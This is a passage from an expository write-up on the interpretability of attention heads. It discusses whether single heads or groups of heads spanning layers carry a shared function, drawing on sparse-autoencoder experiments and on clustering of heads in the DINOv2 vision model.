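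One could count this as one function or as many functions that follow the same template, because the features involved are completely different. For example, the feature for an upcoming multiple-choice answer is never active together with the one for relevant sentiment. To decide, Luger and colleagues examined which features end up close to the "correct answer" feature after multiplication by the head's key weights. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content, so the weights bring these features close to "correct answer" even though they are nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that interacted most strongly with a year feature were all about years.

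The researchers think the answer-selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of the function, "copies relevant content", isn't precise enough to test on every text because it could fit almost anything a copying head does.

The same comparison of weights could help assess groups of heads. If several heads bring together the same otherwise unrelated features, that would be stronger evidence of a common function than similar attention patterns.

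HeadVis also bears on the claim that heads aren't natural parts of a model. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had become more confident that models spread attention features across heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, still suspected this but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They don't count the line-breaking heads, because each of them is interpretable on its own. On this view, an example of superposition would have to be a function that no single head reveals, and a researcher can describe the line-breaking heads either as a group or individually.

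### Where does the group end?

A group within one layer might also be part of a larger unit. A head can be hard to understand without the layers before it, as was the case for another head studied in HeadVis. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country but one of them did not, this head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. In ordinary text, it sometimes attended to words that had nothing to do with places. In a story about a trip to Zambia, for example, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a".

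Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head that attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and wrote features for Zambia at "a". The later head responded to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The two heads are in different layers, so an analysis of either layer alone would miss the connection.

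Jermyn and colleagues tested more generally whether features cross layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4 of an 18-layer model, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. For the same reconstruction error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. This is about the largest saving that one-to-one pairing could produce, because if every active feature in layer 4 had exactly one counterpart in layer 10, merging each pair would halve the total.

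There are several reasons not to conclude that the two layers form a single unit:

- Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 because they contained the clearest induction heads. Two layers with different roles might share less.
- Value vectors show what heads read from a token before attention moves it. Much of what layer 4 reads is probably still in the residual stream at layer 10, so one feature could describe both layers' values even if the heads use them for different purposes.
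- To combine the errors of the separate SAEs, the researchers added them and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If each error is a fraction of its layer's variance and both layers vary equally, dividing by 2 would be correct, and the separate SAEs' error would look 41% too large.

They also trained SAEs on the attention outputs of several layers together, where the second concern is less serious, and again found some advantage over separate SAEs. This makes it more likely that attention features cross layers.

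In vision models, too, similar heads can be found in different layers. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* studied two versions of the image model DINOv2, one with 72 heads and one with 144. The model has a special token that gathers information about the whole image. For each of 50,000 images, the researchers recorded each head's largest attention weight from this token to any image patch. They then clustered heads whose values rose and fell together across the images.

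With two clusters, the smaller model's heads split roughly between the first eight layers and the last four, but some heads in the last four were grouped with the early ones. L11H3, in the final layer, resembled heads in much earlier layers, as did L11H6 in the larger model. The assignments changed slightly when the researchers used another set of images.

These clusters are much larger than a layer, but they are weak evidence of shared functions. One number per image measures how concentrated a head's attention is, but not where in the image that attention falls. Two heads could focus strongly on the same images while attending to different objects in them. The researchers didn't ablate the clusters to test whether the heads in each one work together.

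Heads in the same layer can't use one another's outputs, so the layer is a real boundary in that sense. But this is no reason to expect a function to be confined to one layer, and Haiku's boundary heads and counting heads each occur in more than one.

The methods researchers use make groups within one layer easier to find than groups that span layers. SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa usually describe one layer at a time, so any group they find that way will lie within that layer. Jain and colleagues looked for groups across layers, but only in every fourth layer from 14 to 34, so they would have missed any group members in the layers they skipped.

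Researchers could test how much the layer matters by training a dictionary on all layers at once and examining the features that depend mainly on two heads. If the two heads shared a layer no more often than random pairs of similar depth, head groups would appear to sit within one layer mostly because researchers have looked for them there.
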